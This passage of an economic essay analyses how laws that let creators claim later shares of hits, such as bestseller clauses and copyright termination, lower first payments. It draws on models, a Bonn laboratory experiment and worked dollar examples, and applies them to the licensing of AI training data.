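Suppose the buyer of the thousand works would pay everyone $549.50 for a permanent licence. A new law then lets the maker of a hit claim 20% of its value, or $20,000. The buyer expects ten claims, so it sets aside $200,000, or $200 per work, and cuts the first payment to $349.50. Contributors still receive $549.50 on average, but 990 of them give up $200 each so that the other ten can gain $19,800 each.

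The table compares this with a law that lets the makers of hits claim half the value. The last two columns give the certainty equivalent for contributors with the logarithmic preferences used earlier.

| Later claim on a hit | First payment to everyone | Total paid for a hit | Worth to a contributor with $20,000 in savings | Worth to a contributor with $2,000 in savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $549.50 | $549.50 | $549.50 | $549.50 |
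| 20% | $349.50 | $20,349.50 | $489 | $403 |
| 50% | $49.50 | $50,049.50 | $302 | $117 |

The poorest contributors lose most, because the law makes them trade certain money for a small chance of a large payment later, and they cannot opt out. In a review for the legal website Jotwell, the law professor Christopher Sprigman writes that such laws "beggar all authors" to enrich the few whose works last, who are the least likely to need help. He also finds the usual fairness argument one-sided, because if unpredictable success justifies a bonus for the seller, unpredictable failure should justify a refund for the buyer. No legislature has proposed making 990 contributors return money.

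Nahmias (2020), in *The Cost of Coercion*, adds that these laws move money from an author's youth, when she is more likely to be short of it, to her old age or her heirs. Suppose a work has a one-in-a-hundred chance of becoming a hit, and the maker of a hit can take back rights worth $50,000 after 35 years. A buyer that discounts future money at 5% a year values that loss at about $9,100 today, so it cuts its offer by $91 to cover the chance. A contributor who discounts at 10% values the same chance at only $18.

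Disputes also cost money. If all ten makers of hits had to claim their $20,000 and each claim cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, the buyer would set aside $250 per work and offer $299.50 up front. Each maker of a hit would keep $15,000 of the claim after paying their own lawyers. The average contributor would end up with $449.50, which is $100 less than under a plain lump sum.

### Authors who take their rights back

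In *Efficient Contracting Under The U.S. Copyright Termination Law*, Karas and Kirstein (2017) model the American rule with one author and one publisher, who bargain over a fixed payment and a royalty, knowing that the author may later end the contract and sell the rights elsewhere.

For example, a publisher expects a book to earn $100,000 over its lifetime, $30,000 of it after the 35th year. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and no other costs or offers, an author who will never end the contract gets $50,000. An author who will end it after 35 years and resell the rights for $20,000 gets only $25,000 from the publisher. In that case the publisher earns $70,000 from the book, which together with her $20,000 makes $90,000 to split. Her half is $45,000, and $20,000 of that will come from the resale.

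In general, the first contract pays an author who will end it less by

αγμ + (1 − α)T

Here α is the author's share of the bargaining power, μ is the publisher's expected profit, γ is the fraction of that profit lost when the contract ends, and T is what the author earns by reselling. Both terms are positive, so the total from the first contract is always lower.

Her lifetime income may still be higher. If she could resell the rights for $40,000, the publisher would pay her $15,000 and she would end up with $55,000. Under the model's assumptions, ending the contract raises her lifetime income whenever the rights are worth more to her than to the publisher.

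The royalty determines whether she ends the contract at the right time. With a 10% royalty, she gives up $3,000 of later income to gain $20,000, so she will leave, although the publisher loses $27,000 and the two sides together are $10,000 worse off. Only a royalty above two-thirds would persuade her to stay. Karas and Kirstein conclude that authors who intend to leave should have lower royalties and larger fixed payments than those who intend to stay.

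But publishers mostly use standard contracts and can't tell which authors will leave, so they might assume that everyone will and offer everyone the $25,000. An author who never used her right would then have lost half her income to pay for it. The model also assumes that both sides can foresee the book's profits 35 years ahead, which nobody can do for a novel or a training dataset.

Karas and Kirstein's other 2017 paper, *More Rights, Less Income?*, examines a reform Germany passed at the end of 2016. An author who sold exclusive rights for a flat fee can now license the work to someone else after ten years, while the first publisher keeps the right to use it. In the model, the first publisher decides how much to spend on promotion, and a second publisher appears only if the work succeeds.

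The first publisher expects to share the profits if the work succeeds, so it spends less on promotion and pays the author less. Whether the second contract makes up for this depends on how closely the publishers compete. The author gains if they sell to different audiences, but almost always loses if they sell the same thing to the same people, even if she is a star who can demand most of the second publisher's profit.

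The reform matters little for a non-exclusive AI licence, since the contributor can already sell to other developers, but it matters more for an exclusive one. A developer that expects its rivals to get the same archive in ten years will pay less for exclusivity today, especially if it wants the archive mainly to keep it from them.

### An experiment with an umpire

Theory predicts that a promise of later money lowers the first price, but not by how much. *How Norms Guide Behavior in an Uncertain World* (Kurschilgen, 2013) reports an experiment on the German clause that Kurschilgen ran with Christoph Engel at the University of Bonn in April 2009. Of the 48 student participants, 24 played buyers and 24 played sellers for eight rounds, with a new partner each round.

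In each round, the buyer and seller each started with 500 Taler, a laboratory currency worth a tenth of a euro cent per Taler. The buyer offered a price for a good that had a 25% chance of being worth 1,700 Taler and was otherwise worth 100, so its average value was 500. The seller accepted or refused, and then both learned the true value. Each could then punish the other, losing one Taler to take away three. Because partners never met again, punishment could not improve later deals, so the researchers used it to measure how unfairly people felt treated.

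The participants then played eight more rounds with a version of the bestseller clause, and a third of them served as umpires for a fixed fee. If a good turned out to be worth 1,700, the umpire secretly chose an "appropriate purchase price" between 0 and 1,700. The buyer could make a second offer. If the seller refused it, the umpire's price replaced the original one.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
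|---|---|---|
| Average first offer | 129 | 104 |
| Offers above 100 | 52% | 30% |
| Offers accepted | 141 of 192 (73%) | 106 of 128 (83%) |
| Accepted, counting only people who kept one role | 98 of 128 | 106 of 128 |
| Rounds in which buyers punished sellers | 21% | 12% |

The first price fell, as the critics predict, but by much less than the later claim was worth. When the good was valuable, umpires gave sellers 767 Taler on average, including the first payment, and 38% of umpires split the 1,700 equally. The good was valuable one time in four, so a seller who accepted 104 could expect about 270 in total. The chance of an adjustment was therefore worth about 166 to the seller, and buyers recovered only 25 of that through lower offers.

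More deals closed because the clause let buyers pay a high price only for valuable goods. Without it, sellers often refused offers of 100 or less, and a buyer who offered more lost money whenever the good was worth 100, which happened three times in four. With the clause, sellers were nearly twice as likely to accept offers that carried no risk for the buyer, because they expected a large payment if the good proved valuable. A threshold share has a similar effect. Each extra deal created 500 Taler of value on average, so ten more deals per hundred meetings added an average of 5,000 Taler.

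The clause did not make sellers feel more fairly treated, since they hardly felt cheated without it. When there was no clause, they punished a buyer only twice after a good turned out to be worth 1,700. Buyers felt less cheated with the clause, probably because they lost money less often. These results weaken the German legislators' justification for the clause, which was that it would restore fairness for authors.

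### How far the result carries

Buyers could not have recovered the whole cost of the claim under this design, because the rules did not allow negative prices. They would have had to offer about minus 84 to leave sellers with only the 129 that they could expect before. But buyers could have offered almost nothing and did not, presumably because sellers would have refused. Offers fell during the first rounds of each half and then rose a little, so eight rounds may also have been too few for prices to settle.

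Everyone played without the clause first, so practice could explain part of the change, although the fall in offers remained even after Kurschilgen and Engel allowed for a trend over time. Rulings in the experiment were free and immediate, while Vacano spent more than a decade in court. Buyers and sellers also knew the odds and the final value. An AI contributor knows neither, and if hits are as rare as one in a hundred, a later claim may do much less to persuade her to accept a low price. Sprigman thinks the experiment is too stylised to justify changing the law, and suggests a new version modelled on the American rule.

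### Where the first payment cannot fall

One reply to the critics is that there are many creators and few buyers, so creators do not get a competitive price to begin with. Sprigman finds this argument better than the appeal to fairness but still weak, because a buyer that can force prices down can also subtract the cost of the later claim from the first payment.

A promise of later money can shrink the first payment only until that payment reaches zero. In the earlier example, an informed buyer paid each of the thousand contributors just $20, the cost of handing over a work. If a law gives the makers of hits $20,000 each, the buyer can cut the $20 to nothing, but it cannot charge people for taking their works. The average contributor's income therefore rises from $20 to $200. In Karas and Kirstein's model, an author with a tenth of the bargaining power would get $10,000 from the publisher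 if she could never leave. If she can leave and resell for $20,000, she pays the publisher $11,000 at the start. Real publishers seldom charge authors, so she would probably sign without an upfront payment and later collect $20,000. Such laws are therefore most likely to help contributors who would otherwise get almost nothing, provided the buyer still wants their works.

Another reply is that contributors forecast badly. A contributor who never imagines a hit will not bargain for a share of one, but the law gives her a share anyway. An overconfident contributor may lose, however. If she thinks her chance of a hit is 5% when it is really 1%, she values a claim that pays $20,000 on a hit at up to $1,000, and a buyer who notices could cut her first payment by far more than the $200 the claim is expected to cost. A better argument for the laws is that both sides may underestimate hits. If both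 expect a hit to be worth $100,000 and it turns out to be worth $1 million, a 20% claim pays $200,000, although the buyer planned for only $20,000.

The economist Ruth Towse, in her work on returning rights to authors, separates efficiency from fairness. A law is efficient if it increases the total value that buyers and contributors create, as the extra deals did in Bonn. Moving $200 from each of 990 people to ten others creates no value, but some people might still think it fair for those who made the hits to receive more of the earnings from them, while others might think it fairer to protect the 990. Evidence about first payments can show how much each group gains or loses, but not which view is right.

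### What evidence would decide it

Real contracts could show how far first payments fall. EU countries had to adopt Article 20 by June 2021, but many were late, so researchers could compare advances and flat fees for similar books in countries that adopted it early and late. A commentary from Wolters Kluwer, *The New Copyright Directive*, notes that a few countries already had stronger rules for authors, and prices there should have changed less. Researchers would need the contracts themselves, because buyers might respond by switching from flat fees to royalties.

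If flat fees average $5,000 with a standard deviation of $5,000, and the law lowers them by 5%, researchers would also need about 7,200 contracts on each side of the comparison for the fall to be three times its standard error. It would help to know how many authors later claimed, how much they received and what the claims cost. If first payments fell by $200 and successful claims returned an average of only $50 per contract, most authors would be worse off, even before accounting for risk.

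For AI, the simplest test is to compare what one developer offers for similar work in different countries. An expert in Germany may have a claim to more money later, while an expert in the United States who has signed a work-made-for-hire agreement does not. If the developer offers both the same hourly rate, it either ignores the claim or spreads its cost over everyone, including people who have no such claim. Researchers could tell which by tracking its rates from before it began hiring in Germany.
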